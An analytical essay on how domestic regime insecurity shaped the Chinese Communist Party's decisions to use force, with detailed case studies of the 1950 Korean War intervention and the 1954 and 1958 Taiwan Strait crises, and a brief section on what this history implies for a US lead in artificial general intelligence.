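# Regime insecurity and the Chinese Communist Party's decisions to use force

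## How domestic threats can lead a government to fight, compromise or wait

Since the Chinese Communist Party took power in China in 1949, its leaders have faced a revolt in Tibet, a famine, mass protests in Beijing and separatist violence in the far west. Scholars of international relations disagree about how such troubles affect what leaders do abroad. Some expect rulers in difficulty to start a war. Others expect them to make concessions to foreign governments so they can deal with opponents at home, or to retaliate unusually hard against any state that seems to be exploiting their weakness.

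In 1962 China's leaders both compromised and fought. The Great Leap Forward, a campaign of mass mobilisation and collective farming meant to produce very fast growth, had ended in a famine that killed between 20 and 30 million people. The economy had shrunk by 27 per cent in 1961 alone. The leadership conceded land to North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan in border talks during the year, but in October it sent the army against India over another disputed stretch of border.

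M. Taylor Fravel, a political scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has made the most detailed study of these choices. *Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation* (Fravel 2005) gives the famine figures and explains why China's leaders have so often given up territorial claims. *Power Shifts and Escalation* (Fravel 2007) explains why they have sometimes fought for them. By Fravel's count, China's leaders offered concessions in seventeen of the country's twenty-three territorial disputes between 1949 and 2005, and used force in six. In some disputes, including the one with India, they did both.

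### Whose security

National security is the safety of the country's territory, people and independence. Regime security is the safety of the Communist Party's hold on power. Leader security is the safety of a leader's hold on office within the party. An event can improve one of these while damaging another.

When the Soviet Union doubled its infantry divisions in the Russian Far East and Mongolia in the late 1960s, it threatened China's national security regardless of who ruled in Beijing. Leader security is harder to observe because senior politicians rarely reveal their own weakness. The nearest example in the famine years is Mao Zedong, who withdrew from day-to-day domestic policymaking in 1960 while Liu Shaoqi and Deng Xiaoping took charge of the recovery. Their success would have strengthened the party but might have reduced Mao's authority within it.

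Between 1989 and 1991 China's national security improved while the party's regime security worsened. The decline of the Soviet Union removed the one serious threat to China's northern border. Over the same years the party put down the Tiananmen protests by force, Western governments imposed sanctions, and socialist governments fell across Eastern Europe. Fravel calls this a period of unprecedented regime insecurity, the condition in which rulers face serious internal threats such as rebellion or a crisis of legitimacy. By the 1990s Chinese analysts also already distinguished "political security", the party's official term for the safety of its leadership and of the socialist system, from territorial and economic security.

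Very few people decide on war in China. The top leader has the greatest say and works through the Politburo (the party's leading committee), its smaller Standing Committee, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. In July 1954 the Politburo told the army to plan the shelling of Jinmen, an island just off the Chinese coast held by the Nationalist government on Taiwan. The Standing Committee discussed the Indian border during a ten-day meeting in January 1960 and chose to seek a settlement through mutual concessions. In June 1962 the Central Military Commission ordered five coastal provinces to prepare for a Nationalist attack. The General Staff issued its advance order for war with India on 8 October that year, and an enlarged Politburo meeting heard Mao's case for the war ten days later, so the wider meeting probably endorsed a choice that a smaller group had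 already made. Outsiders know less about how these bodies work under pressure today. *China's Military Decision-Making* (2023), a volume on crises between Beijing and Washington, describes the subject as understudied.

### Diversionary war

A diversionary war is a conflict that rulers start to draw attention away from trouble at home or to rally support. Powell (2014), in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, uses the political scientist Jack Levy's broad definition, the use of force for domestic political purposes, and illustrates it with Shakespeare's Henry IV, who advises his son to "busy giddy minds with foreign quarrels".

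According to this argument, rulers who fear that growing discontent threatens their position provoke a confrontation over a foreign dispute that the public cares about. People then turn their anger on the foreign country, or decide that a country in danger needs its current leaders, and the domestic opposition loses support. In a variant called gambling for resurrection, unpopular leaders fight to prove their competence. That would give them a reason to choose a powerful opponent, whereas leaders who only wanted to rally the public would do better to choose a familiar enemy next door.

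To show that a government fought to divert attention from domestic unrest, a historian would want records of leaders discussing the public mood as a reason to fight. It would also help if the dispute had been dormant until the unrest began, and if the government had publicised the fighting heavily. The explanation would be weaker if the other side had moved first, or if the government had been seeking a settlement at the time, since a settlement would end the distraction.

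Influential people have applied this idea to China. In August 2023 Joe Biden, then US president, called the country's economic difficulties a "ticking time bomb" that might push its leaders to "do bad things". Fravel (2023), in *The Myth of Chinese Diversionary War*, quotes the remark and disputes it. Fravel argues that Chinese leaders have rarely if ever started a conflict purely as a diversion, partly because they control public opinion and protest more than other governments do and so need diversions less.

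A diversionary conflict might also fail to win public support. In *Domestic Kindling, International Sparks?*, Alkon and Logan (2025) surveyed Chinese nationals to test whether discontent over the coronavirus and an economic slowdown changed their foreign policy preferences. They found no such link across hundreds of statistical specifications and subgroups. This is evidence against the theory's claim about the public. It is weaker evidence about the Politburo, whose members could wrongly expect a conflict to rally support.

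Autocrats do sometimes use force abroad to distract from trouble at home. The Harris School of Public Policy's *Protest Proxy War* describes research by Austin Wright, Konstantin Sonin and three co-authors on Russia's conduct in eastern Ukraine before the full invasion of 2022. They compared 1.87 million recorded ceasefire violations, according to the Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, with detailed data on anti-government protests in Russia between April 2015 and February 2022, and found that Moscow escalated for this reason. But Russia was already fighting there through proxies and could easily raise the level of violence. Starting a war is a much larger step. Argentina took such a step over the Falkland Islands and Turkey did over Cyprus. Both should be easy cases for diversionary theory to explain, but Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*,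 found surprisingly little support for it in either. Statistical tests across many countries have given mixed results, and Reilly (2025) points out that most of the literature concerns democracies.

### Domestic mobilisation

Rulers can also use a foreign conflict to persuade people to work or sacrifice for a government programme. The political scientist Thomas Christensen developed this argument in a book on China and the United States in the early Cold War. In his account, leaders adopt an expensive plan, find that people will not readily make the sacrifices it requires, and raise tension with a foreign enemy to make those sacrifices look necessary. They have no reason to want a large war, because it would use up resources the plan needs.

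Domestic mobilisation and diversion both serve a purpose at home, but while a leader who diverts is afraid of the public, one who mobilises may be entirely confident and may be asking more of the public because things seem to be going well. The standard example is Mao in August 1958, when Chinese guns opened fire on Jinmen just as the Great Leap was beginning.

The case that leaders started a crisis to mobilise the country for a domestic programme is stronger if they linked the two in their own words and the timing followed the programme's calendar. If military preparations began earlier, in response to something the adversary had done, that would suggest that mobilisation affected the date of the attack more than the decision to attack. Fravel reaches roughly this conclusion about 1958. In his account, Mao's wish to mobilise the country explains why the shelling began in late August, while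 China's worsening position against Taiwan and the United States explains why the army had been preparing since the start of the year. Fravel finds no other territorial dispute in which mobilisation played a part.

### Compromise in exchange for help

The political scientist Steven David argued that in much of the developing world, the threat most likely to remove a leader is a coup or a rebellion. He argued that leaders there "omnibalance", aligning against whichever danger to their rule is most pressing, foreign or domestic, rather than only against other states, as conventional balance-of-power theories assume. They will even side with a foreign adversary if it can help against an enemy at home. Fravel extends David's argument from alliances to territorial disputes.

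A government with a territorial dispute can escalate, compromise or wait. Waiting, which means repeating the claim and doing nothing else, is usually the least risky course, because escalation may end in defeat and concessions may bring accusations of weakness that end a leader's career. But waiting also has drawbacks, since an open claim strains relations with the neighbour and limits what the two governments can do for each other. A government can tolerate this in calm years. When a rebellion breaks out near the border, the neighbour's attitude matters much more, because the neighbour can shelter the rebels or shut them out.

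Rulers facing unrest at home can offer a neighbour land in exchange for help. The neighbour can seal its side of the border, hand over rebel leaders, attack rebel bases, or recognise the government's claim to the region in revolt. If the unrest is in cities far from any border, the neighbour can still offer trade, and ending the tension frees money and attention for use at home. Fravel calls the outcome a "diversionary peace" and adds that the motive need not be benign, since the government may want quiet borders so that it can carry out repression behind them.

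Rulers will concede territory in return for help against internal enemies only if they can accept the loss. Fravel sorts China's disputes into three classes. In homeland disputes, over Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macao, the party ties its legitimacy to recovering the territory, and hardly any help would justify giving it up. In offshore disputes, over small uninhabited islands, the claims are easy to maintain and the other claimants can offer little help against unrest on the mainland. Compromise makes the most sense in frontier disputes, along China's land borders, where ethnic minorities live on both sides and neighbours can do the most to ease or worsen unrest.

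If regime insecurity explains a compromise, a government that had previously refused to talk should make an offer soon after unrest starts, and the neighbour should give something in return. Concessions made in quiet years count against the explanation. So do signs that the leaders were seeking support against a foreign power, because ordinary balancing between states could then explain the same treaty. Fravel acknowledges that three Chinese compromises were not prompted by domestic threats: an offer to Burma in 1956, the transfer of an island to North Vietnam in 1957, and a division of river islands with Russia in 2004.

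### Trouble at home that magnifies a loss abroad

The remaining mechanism starts when a foreign rival does something like send troops into a disputed area or gain a new ally. Rulers who feel secure might treat this as a nuisance, but rulers facing famine or revolt are more likely to conclude that the rival has noticed their weakness, means to exploit it, and will keep pushing until someone stops it. They may also doubt that they could resist stronger pressure later, and fear that a feeble response would itself set off unrest. Each of these concerns makes an early and forceful response more attractive.

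Unlike in diversion, the rulers would have no reason to fight without the rival's move, however bad things were at home. By this reasoning, Fravel forecast that China's leaders would become more sensitive to external challenges during economic difficulty and might lash out to deter other countries from taking advantage. Fravel also warned that more foreign pressure at such a time "could easily backfire".

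Statements by leaders that tie the foreign challenge to the domestic crisis are the most direct evidence. In June 1962 Zhou Enlai, the premier, complained in a speech that the Americans, the Nationalists on Taiwan and the Soviet leadership were exploiting China's difficulties. A second test is whether similar pressure produces a milder reaction when the country is calm. In 1986 and 1987 China and India again moved troops up to their disputed border but stopped short of war, and Fravel gives China's greater internal stability as one of three reasons. The other two are that India's advance covered a much smaller area than in 1962 and that China was able to match its deployments, so the episode does not show how much domestic calm mattered by itself. An attack on a rival that had done nothing new would count directly against the mechanism.

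### Fravel's theory of force

Fravel builds on the theory of preventive war, in which a state fights now to avoid fighting or conceding later from a weaker position. In the usual version, leaders worry about their country's general decline, and the two sides need not have a particular quarrel. Fravel narrows the idea to what he calls a state's bargaining power in a single territorial dispute.

A state's bargaining power in a territorial dispute depends on how much of the disputed land it already holds and how well it can project military force over the whole disputed area, including the parts it does not hold. Holding land matters because the other side would have to take it by force. Military strength matters only if it can be used in the disputed area, so a large army stationed elsewhere does not help. China has been weak on both counts over Taiwan. It holds almost none of the disputed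 land, and when Fravel wrote, it could not have taken the island. It has been far stronger against most of its land neighbours.

A government with plenty of bargaining power can expect a good settlement from diplomacy, so it can be patient. Force becomes more attractive when that power declines. The adversary may bring in more troops, fortify its positions or acquire new weapons for use in the area. It may also build roads, hold elections on the contested land or formally annex it. Once leaders conclude that they are losing the dispute, doing nothing starts to look more harmful in the long run than fighting does in the short run. They can then use force to seize land, or to show resolve and so deter the other side from going further. Decline has this effect on both strong and weak claimants, though the same loss will alarm a state more if it holds little of the land. Because the side that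 is gaining in a territorial dispute has good reason to wait, the theory contradicts the common expectation that rising powers are the dangerous ones.

Two other variables strengthen or weaken the effect. The first is the military, economic or symbolic value of the land. This value seldom changes during a dispute, although the discovery of oil can raise it quickly, so it explains which disputes turn violent better than it explains when they do. The second is the other threats the state faces at home or abroad. Force is most likely when a rival is strengthening its position in an important dispute and the government also faces other threats.

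Domestic trouble enters the theory through that second variable. It makes a loss of bargaining power look larger, but has no effect when there is no loss. Fravel concludes that when China's leaders used force during domestic unrest, the unrest had sharpened their sense of decline rather than given them a separate reason to fight.

This suggests why, in 1962, China sought border settlements with North Korea, Mongolia and Pakistan but fought India. The first three were willing to negotiate and were not gaining ground at China's expense, so a frightened leadership could secure quiet borders by settling with them. India was setting up new posts on disputed land and refused to hold talks without preconditions. The famine made China's leaders keener to settle with the other three countries and also quicker to see India as a threat.

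The answer is persuasive, but it limits what the theory can predict. If regime insecurity can lead to either concessions or war, an observer cannot tell which to expect just from knowing that a government is in trouble. An analyst must also establish what the rival is doing and whether it will bargain, without inferring either from the outcome. Leaders' perceptions are also hard to establish. Fravel infers them largely from Chinese memoirs, chronicles and official histories, many of them from party or army publishing houses that have good reason to present China's wars as reluctant responses to provocation. The theory also covers only land disputes. Fravel leaves out the 1979 invasion of Vietnam because territory was not its main purpose, and grants that declining bargaining power does not explain China's assaults on Vietnamese border hills in the early 1980s.

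### Why the history bears on artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans across a wide variety of tasks. A large US lead in AGI could leave China's leaders expecting less bargaining power in many disputes at once, and most of their past uses of force over territory stemmed from a loss of bargaining power. No government has yet faced such a lead, so their conduct since 1949 is the best available evidence of how they might respond and whether insecurity at home would make them more likely to settle or attack.

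## Korea, 1950: a foreign army near the border of a new regime

Chinese troops began crossing the Yalu River into Korea on 19 October 1950, when the People's Republic was barely a year old. North Korea had invaded the South in June and by August held almost the whole peninsula. On 15 September a United Nations force under US command landed at Inchon, behind the North Korean lines, and the invading army collapsed. South Korean troops crossed the 38th parallel, the pre-war boundary, on 30 September, and US troops followed on 7 October. China's leaders spent those weeks arguing about whether to fight the United States and changed their decision more than once. The messages they sent to Moscow and to each other are the best evidence of whether they feared for the country or for the party.

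### A government one year old

The party had won the civil war but was far from secure. Chen (1994) reports in *China's Road to the Korean War* that it took over an economy in which industrial output had fallen to half its 1936 level, heavy industry had shrunk by almost 70 per cent, and inflation was out of control. The defeated Nationalists held Taiwan, where Chiang Kai-shek still claimed to lead the government of all China. They also had agents and armed followers on the mainland.

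The Korean War led many people in China to doubt that the Communists would last. In *China's Intervention in the Korean War Revisited* (2016), the historian Donggil Kim uses internal news bulletins to describe the panic. People in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin withdrew their savings and rushed to buy rice, clothing and penicillin. Rumours spread that a third world war would start in September and that General Douglas MacArthur, the UN commander, had agreed to put Chiang back in power. Mao Zedong received such reports daily.

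On 23 July the leadership ordered a campaign to suppress counter-revolutionaries, whose activities it described as "directed by imperialists abroad". It issued a harsher directive on 10 October, nine days before Chinese troops crossed the Yalu. The campaign began three months before China entered the war but became far more violent once the country was fighting. In 1954 Xu Zirong, a deputy minister of public security, put the number executed at 712,000.

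### Preparations in the summer

China was preparing to fight well before any foreign army approached its border. On 2 July the premier, Zhou Enlai, told the Soviet ambassador that if US troops crossed the 38th parallel, Chinese soldiers disguised as Koreans would oppose them. He asked for Soviet air cover. Stalin answered that he would do his best, which a book review on the website E-IR describes as a very general promise. On 7 July the Central Military Commission set up a Northeast Border Defence Army. On 12 July Mao told a North Korean general that 320,000 soldiers were available if Pyongyang wanted them. Unlike Zhou's offer, Mao's did not depend on US troops crossing the parallel.

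Gao Gang, who commanded the north-east, told senior officers in August that if the Americans took Korea, they would build up their forces there and attack China, so it was better to destroy them outside Chinese territory. But Gao also reported that the troops were unprepared, and Stalin ignored North Korea's requests for Chinese help, so China did not send troops into Korea at that point.

Kim also suggests a domestic motive, because a quick North Korean victory would have ended the rumours and steadied the party's rule with little sacrifice. This is plausible, but Kim infers it from the reports reaching Mao, and the leaders' statements from August are about American power. Their enthusiasm also faded after Inchon, when both the border and the party were in more danger. On 21 September Liu Shaoqi, one of Mao's closest colleagues, admitted to Soviet officials that the bourgeoisie, the leaders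 of the small non-Communist parties and some young soldiers were hesitant or opposed.

### Two answers to Stalin

On 1 October, after the North Korean army had collapsed, Stalin asked China in *Ciphered Telegram, Filippov to Mao Zedong and Zhou Enlai* (1950) to move at least five or six divisions to the 38th parallel and call them volunteers. Filippov was Stalin's code name. Two contradictory replies from Mao survive, both dated 2 October.

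Chinese editors published the first text in 1987. In it, Mao announced that China had decided to send troops and would start moving twelve divisions on 15 October. Historians long cited this as proof that he had made up his mind by then. The second text came from the Russian archives in the 1990s, in a report by the Soviet ambassador, Roshchin (1950), *Ciphered Telegram from Roshchin in Beijing to Filippov*. In this one, Mao declined to send troops for the time being, explaining that his divisions were badly equipped and that a war with the United States could drag in the Soviet Union.

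The Russian scholar Alexandre Mansourov suggested that the Chinese authorities might have falsified their version. The Chinese historian Shen Zhihua checked the party archive and reported his findings in the Cold War International History Project's *More New Evidence On the Cold War in Asia*. The original exists in Mao's handwriting and is longer than the published text, but it lacks the staff signature that usually recorded a telegram's dispatch. Shen concluded that Mao had probably drafted it, failed to win over his colleagues at a meeting that afternoon, and given Roshchin the other message orally. Kim also holds that Mao never sent the draft.

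Shen and Kim disagree about what the second message meant. Shen thinks Mao still intended to fight and was buying time to persuade his colleagues and bargain for Soviet aid, since Mao called the message preliminary and wrote that no final decision had been taken. Kim treats it as a refusal. The day after the message, Mao told a North Korean envoy that China would help in any way except by sending troops, and Stalin informed Kim Il-sung, North Korea's leader, that the Chinese had refused. Both may be right, because Mao could have wanted to fight without yet having the support to do so. The government's answer would then have been a real refusal for as long as his colleagues opposed intervention.

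In both texts, Mao counted discontent inside China among the risks of going to war. In the draft, he warned that a stalemate combined with an open US declaration of war would upset the "national bourgeoisie" (business owners whom the party still tolerated) and others who were afraid of fighting. In the message Stalin received, he wrote that a defeat would wreck the plans for reconstruction and that "many people in the country will be dissatisfied".

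### The Politburo divides

Most of the leaders who met on 4 October opposed intervention. According to Kim, they argued that the country needed to recover from decades of war, the economy was weak, and land reform had not reached the newly conquered areas. Rebels and Nationalist agents were still at large, and the new regime had not consolidated its power. The army's weapons were far behind those of the Americans, who would also control the air and sea. Mao conceded that all this was reasonable but answered that they would feel sad to stand by while a neighbour was in danger. By the end of the next day he had persuaded them. Historians have no official minutes of these meetings and rely largely on memoirs.

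Stalin had meanwhile written *Letter, Cde. Filippov for Mao Zedong* (1950), in which he called Mao's point about domestic discontent new to him. He took it to mean that the bourgeois parties in China's governing coalition might exploit a war to act against the Communist Party. He wrote that only the Chinese could judge that, but that if war was inevitable, "let it be waged now", before Japan recovered its military strength. Roshchin delivered the letter late on 6 October, after the Politburo had changed its mind, so the letter cannot have caused the change.

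*Ciphered Telegram No. 25348* (Roshchin, 1950) records Mao's response. Mao agreed that if there had to be a war, it should come now, and he proposed sending at least nine divisions. He wanted Soviet aircraft to protect Chinese cities as well as the troops. He told the ambassador that US bombing could destroy industry and disrupt the economy, and that the resulting discontent might put the government "in an extremely difficult position".

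Zhou flew to the Black Sea to settle the terms. Stalin would not provide prompt air cover, and on 11 October the two men agreed that China would stay out. Roshchin's *Ciphered Telegram No. 25544* (1950) reports that Mao accepted this on 12 October. According to Roshchin's *Ciphered Telegram No. 25612* (1950), Mao called the ambassador in on 13 October and told him that the senior leaders had discussed the matter again and thought "we should help the Koreans".

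Mao gave Zhou his reasons for intervening in *Telegram Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai* (1950). Chinese troops could begin by attacking South Korean units and setting up bases in the mountains north of a line between Pyongyang and Wonsan. If China did nothing and the enemy reached the Yalu, he wrote, "the reactionary arrogance at home and abroad will increase", the whole north-eastern army would be tied down on the border, and the enemy would control southern Manchuria's power supply. Mao also hoped to lease Soviet weapons instead of buying them, which would leave money for construction and help keep most of the population united behind the war. Stalin then made it clear that his air force would not fight in Korea even two and a half months later, but Mao went ahead.

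In early October, Mao and his colleagues cited internal enemies and discontent mainly as reasons for caution, but on October 13 Mao cited the prospect of emboldened enemies at home as a reason to fight.

### Border security or revolutionary momentum

For three decades most Western scholars followed Allen Whiting's *China Crosses the Yalu* (1960). Whiting concluded from Western intelligence, Chinese newspapers and radio broadcasts that China fought reluctantly to protect its border. In his account, Beijing first hoped for a political settlement and began serious military preparations only in September. It tried to deter the Americans with public and private warnings, and sent troops when these failed.

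Chen used Chinese documents and interviews to challenge this, showing that preparations began in July and that Mao was leaning towards intervention in early August, weeks before Inchon. Chen argues that Mao wanted to drive the Americans off the peninsula and win a glorious victory, and that the decision also served the revolution at home. Mao worried that revolutionary movements lose their energy after they win power. In mid-1949 he and his colleagues concluded privately that the danger of direct US intervention in China had passed, but they kept warning the public about it. Chen takes this as a sign that an outside enemy was useful for keeping the revolution moving.

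This is good evidence that Mao practised domestic mobilisation in 1949, but weaker evidence about October 1950, when there was a real foreign army near the border and the leaders who talked about Chinese society mostly did so to argue for staying out. Mao was also preparing for a war that might bring US bombers over Shanghai, which is far more than mobilisation requires. Archival evidence has also weakened Chen's account of the decision. Chen assumed that Mao sent the draft of 2 October and that the top leaders broadly agreed by then, but Shen points out that this appears to be wrong if the Russian version is correct.

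Whiting's dates have proved wrong, but much of his argument about motive still holds. *Fighting for reputation* (Cheng 2014) collects the leaders' strategic reasoning from Chinese histories and memoirs. The leaders saw US moves in Korea, Taiwan and Indochina as parts of one plan and compared it with Japan's route into China. Zhou argued on 4 October that if China had to face the Americans on one of three fronts, Korea offered the best terrain and the easiest access to Soviet help. Years later he recalled Mao's view that a permanent standoff on the Yalu would have made China's own rebuilding impossible. Peng Dehuai, who commanded the troops, used the logic of preventive war when he told them that the enemy would be better armed in three to five years while China's equipment would hardly have improved.

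### Whether US assurances could have kept China out

Chen sees little chance that anything could have prevented the war between China and the United States. Thomas Christensen, the political scientist behind the mobilisation theory, examined the question in *Threats, Assurances, and the Last Chance for Peace* (1992). A threat deters only if the other side also believes that holding back will keep it safe. Christensen argued that Washington had destroyed that belief in June by sending the Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, after promising in January to stay out of China's civil war. *Chinese Conflict Calculus and Behavior* (1978) had made a similar point, adding that MacArthur's contradictory statements about US aims did further damage. In late August, MacArthur called Taiwan an unsinkable aircraft carrier, and US planes strafed the Chinese border town of Andong, an attack Washington later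 admitted was a mistake.

China's signals to the United States failed too. Early on 3 October, Zhou warned through the Indian ambassador, K. M. Panikkar, that China would intervene if US forces crossed the parallel. Thompson notes in *China Threatens Intervention in Korean War* that the State Department passed the warning to the army the same day. American officials thought the warning was a bluff and doubted Panikkar's reliability.

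Christensen thought a US halt at the parallel had a better chance of keeping China out than a later halt at the narrow neck of the peninsula, between Pyongyang and Wonsan. Kim is more hopeful about the neck. In Kim's view, China mainly wanted in October to occupy the far north without a battle, and assumed the Americans would stop once Chinese troops arrived. As late as 14 October Mao believed the Americans had not yet decided whether to attack Pyongyang. But a halt at the neck might only have postponed the fighting. In his telegram of 13 October Mao also expected Soviet artillery and tanks in about six months, after which his army could attack US forces. And on 6 October he had told Roshchin that it would be better to let the Americans advance further north, where they would be spread out and easier to defeat.

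A halt at the parallel looks more promising, largely because most of the Chinese leadership was unwilling to fight. Mao had been willing since July, but his opponents would have had a much stronger case without a US army moving towards the Yalu. An assurance could have worked without convincing Mao, provided it kept the majority against him.

### The party or the country

Fear for the country and fear for party rule are very hard to separate as motives here. A hostile army on the Yalu would have threatened Manchuria's factories and power stations whoever governed in Beijing. That army also belonged to a power protecting a rival Chinese government, so a defeat could have ended Communist rule. The leaders spoke of these dangers together, and their successors might speak of a US lead in AGI in the same way. None of the October messages refers to a threat to Mao's own position, so they don't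 support an explanation based on leader security.

The effects of the two fears are somewhat easier to tell apart. China's internal situation hardly changed between 2 and 13 October, yet its policy changed several times. The US advance and the terms of Soviet help did change in that period, so they explain the reversals better. Worry about the party's hold on power could also be a reason for peace as well as war. The officials who mentioned rebels and an unconsolidated regime on 4 October wanted peace so that the party could deal with these problems.

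The diversion explanation fits the evidence badly, because Mao expected the war to increase discontent. The idea that trouble at home magnifies a foreign threat fits better. Cheng argues that China's leaders worried most about looking weak when they feared that foreign and domestic enemies were working together. The July order against counter-revolutionaries and Mao's line about reactionaries "at home and abroad" both show that fear. But Mao's line is one phrase in a telegram mostly about troops, aircraft and money, and a secure Chinese government might well have fought the same army. Regime insecurity probably made the US advance look more dangerous to Mao, while for most of his colleagues it was a reason to hold back until he overruled them.

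## The Taiwan Strait under Mao: 1954, 1958 and 1962

The Korean War saved the Nationalist government on Taiwan. China had been preparing to invade the island in 1950, but postponed the attack when the US Seventh Fleet moved into the strait that June. After the armistice in 1953, Chiang Kai-shek still held Taiwan and small islands along the Chinese coast, some of which his forces used as bases for raids on the mainland. China shelled the coastal islands in 1954 and again in 1958. In 1962 Chiang prepared to invade the mainland and China moved troops to the coast in response, but no war followed. The dispute and the adversaries were the same in all three crises, but conditions inside China changed greatly.

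### 1954: trying to stop a treaty

Washington and Taipei drew closer after the Korean War. They signed an Agreement on Mutual Military Understanding in September 1953, and US deliveries of fighter aircraft made it harder for China to win control of the air over the strait. In May and June 1954 officials from both governments publicly discussed a full defence treaty. The United States had recently signed security treaties with Australia, New Zealand, Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, and was setting up another alliance in South-East Asia. Korea and Germany were already divided, and the Geneva Conference was dividing Vietnam that summer. According to Fravel, China's leaders believed that a treaty would "legalize" Taiwan's separation from the mainland.

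The Politburo responded in early July by launching a propaganda campaign under the slogan "We Must Liberate Taiwan" and ordering the army to prepare to shell Jinmen and seize the remaining coastal islands, starting with the Dachens further north. On 7 July Mao told the Politburo that Taiwan was a long-term problem, but that they had to find some way "to destroy the possibility" of a treaty. The shelling was due to start in early August, but floods in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, delayed it until 3 September.

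Mao also had a Chinese audience in mind. He complained that the leadership was about six months late in putting the liberation of Taiwan before the people, and said that failing to do so now would be "a serious political mistake". The task he wanted people to take up was Taiwan itself, although this sounds a little like domestic mobilisation. Fravel reports a consensus among Cold War historians that China was signalling opposition to the growing ties between Washington and Taipei.

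The signal did not stop the United States and Taiwan from signing their treaty in December 1954. China took the Dachens in early 1955, but Congress authorised the president to defend the other coastal islands if he thought Taiwan's safety required it, and Washington made nuclear threats that spring. Zhou Enlai offered talks in April, and from August Chinese and US ambassadors met regularly in Geneva.

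### 1958: tension and the Great Leap Forward

On 23 August 1958 Chinese artillery began shelling Jinmen again, along with Mazu, another Nationalist-held island group, and fired several hundred thousand shells in two months. Mao and his colleagues were at Beidaihe, where the Politburo had been meeting since 17 August to discuss industry and the people's communes, the very large collectives through which the Great Leap Forward reorganised the countryside. In the days after the shelling began, they returned to discussing how to double steel production.

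In *Useful Adversaries* (1996), Christensen applies the theory of domestic mobilisation to the Great Leap Forward and compares Mao with Harry Truman, whose conflict with the Chinese Communists between 1947 and 1950 helped win American support for containing the Soviet Union. The comparison shows that mobilisation doesn't require a dictatorship.

In speeches translated by the Cold War International History Project, Mao himself linked the crisis to mobilisation at home. On 5 September he told the Supreme State Council that a tense situation could stir up "the backward people" and those in the middle, and so "promote the Great Leap Forward in economic construction". He also wanted every commune to organise a militia. Three days later he said that 30 to 40 million people had joined protests that summer over US and British intervention in the Middle East, and that the Taiwan crisis would probably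 bring out 300 million. Wu Lengxi, who ran the official news agency and attended many of the leaders' meetings, recalled Mao saying that the army had fired 30,000 shells that day to coincide with a mass rally in Tiananmen Square.

The historian Chen Jian, who also stressed revolutionary momentum in China's decision to enter the Korean War, reaches a similar view. According to Majalla's *The Second Taiwan Strait Crisis, Mao and the Middle East*, Chen argues that Mao needed to rally the public before he could introduce the communes, and also wanted to react to events in the Middle East and test US support for Chiang. In a 2012 H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Chen criticised a later book by Christensen for giving too little weight to domestic politics and mobilisation in 1958.

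Mao's speeches are weaker evidence of his motive than they appear. He gave them two weeks after the shelling began, when the crisis had alarmed people far more than he expected. In the 5 September speech, he also found a benefit in almost everything that hostile governments had done to China. He argued that the US trade embargo helped the country by making it self-reliant, and that China was better off without diplomatic recognition from the West. He might likewise have praised the tension without having started the crisis to create it.

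Mao's first instructions do not fit well with the idea that he wanted the battle mainly to excite the public, because they kept it out of the newspapers. According to Wu, Mao said on the evening of 23 August that it was China's turn to create tension for a purpose, but the purpose he gave was to teach the Americans a lesson. He told Wu to hold back the agency's own reports on the bombardment for a few days. When Peng Dehuai, the defence minister, suggested stories about the heroism of the gunners, the leaders agreed that reporters could write them but not yet publish them. By early September the leaders had concluded that the Americans were afraid of a war, and the rallies grew after that.

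Wu published this account in the 1990s, and the translators caution that none of the material comes directly from Chinese archives. But the letters and speeches broadly support him on this point. On 18 August Mao wrote to Peng that the shelling would deal with Chiang "directly and the Americans indirectly".

### Preparations before the summer

China had reasons to act in the strait well before its leaders were considering the communes. In March 1957 they learned that the United States planned to base nuclear-capable Matador missiles on Taiwan. US and Nationalist forces held exercises in the strait in November. The next month China suspended the ambassadors' talks because Washington had replaced its ambassador with a lower-ranking official. Zhou had been offering "peaceful unification" since 1955, but by the end of 1957 the leadership had decided that negotiation would not recover Taiwan.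 Reports in January 1958 suggested that the United States might explicitly extend its defence commitment to Jinmen, and in March Washington merged seventeen military aid agencies into a single Taiwan command.

Military planning went on at the same time. On 18 December 1957 Mao asked Peng to consider moving air force units into Fujian during 1958. The air force submitted a plan in January, and on 27 April two generals in Fujian submitted another for a large artillery blockade of Jinmen. This sequence is the evidence for Fravel's view that external decline explains the preparations, while mobilisation explains only the date.

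The claim about preparation holds up fairly well, with some qualifications. Mao announced the Great Leap at the beginning of 1958, so the April plan came after it and cannot by itself rule out a domestic motive. The missiles, the suspended talks and Mao's December note all came before the announcement. Mao wrote the note in response to a report that Nationalist aircraft were dropping leaflets and gifts over the mainland, which made "a very bad impression on the masses". The party's standing with the public was therefore a small part of the problem from the start, though the report's remedy was to shoot the planes down. An operational plan also does not prove a decision to attack, because armies draw up many plans they never use.

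### Why the guns opened fire in late August

Fravel's explanation of the date is less certain, because events in the Middle East could explain it at least as well. US marines landed in Lebanon on 15 July. Three days later the Central Military Commission held an urgent meeting, where Peng passed on Mao's instructions to move aircraft into Fujian and shell Jinmen in support of the Arabs. The aircraft arrived on 27 July. That morning Mao wrote to Peng that he now thought it better to wait. The trouble in the Middle East would take time to settle, he wrote, so "why should we be in a big hurry?" He preferred to strike after a Nationalist attack, if one came.

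The letter shows that Mao nearly began the crisis a month earlier, before the Beidaihe meeting opened. When the shelling started, he called the timing perfect, because the UN General Assembly had just asked the United States and Britain to withdraw their troops from Lebanon and Jordan. By then China had also won control of the air along the coast, and more artillery had arrived. The Lebanon landing cannot explain plans that the army had submitted in April, although the Hudson Institute treats the landing as the main cause of the crisis.

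Mobilisation was probably one of several reasons for starting the bombardment in late August. It explains the size of the September rallies and the militia drive better than it explains the date of the first salvo. It may also be partly mistaken to look for a single reason. *Mao and China's relations with the superpowers in the 1950s* (Sheng, 2008) describes Mao as acting in the strait without a long-term strategy or a short-term plan. In the July letter Mao admitted that he often planned too quickly and miscalculated. In October Zhou told a Soviet diplomat that China had originally meant to recover the coastal islands first and Taiwan later, whereas Wu remembered that Mao called the bombardment a probe in its first days.

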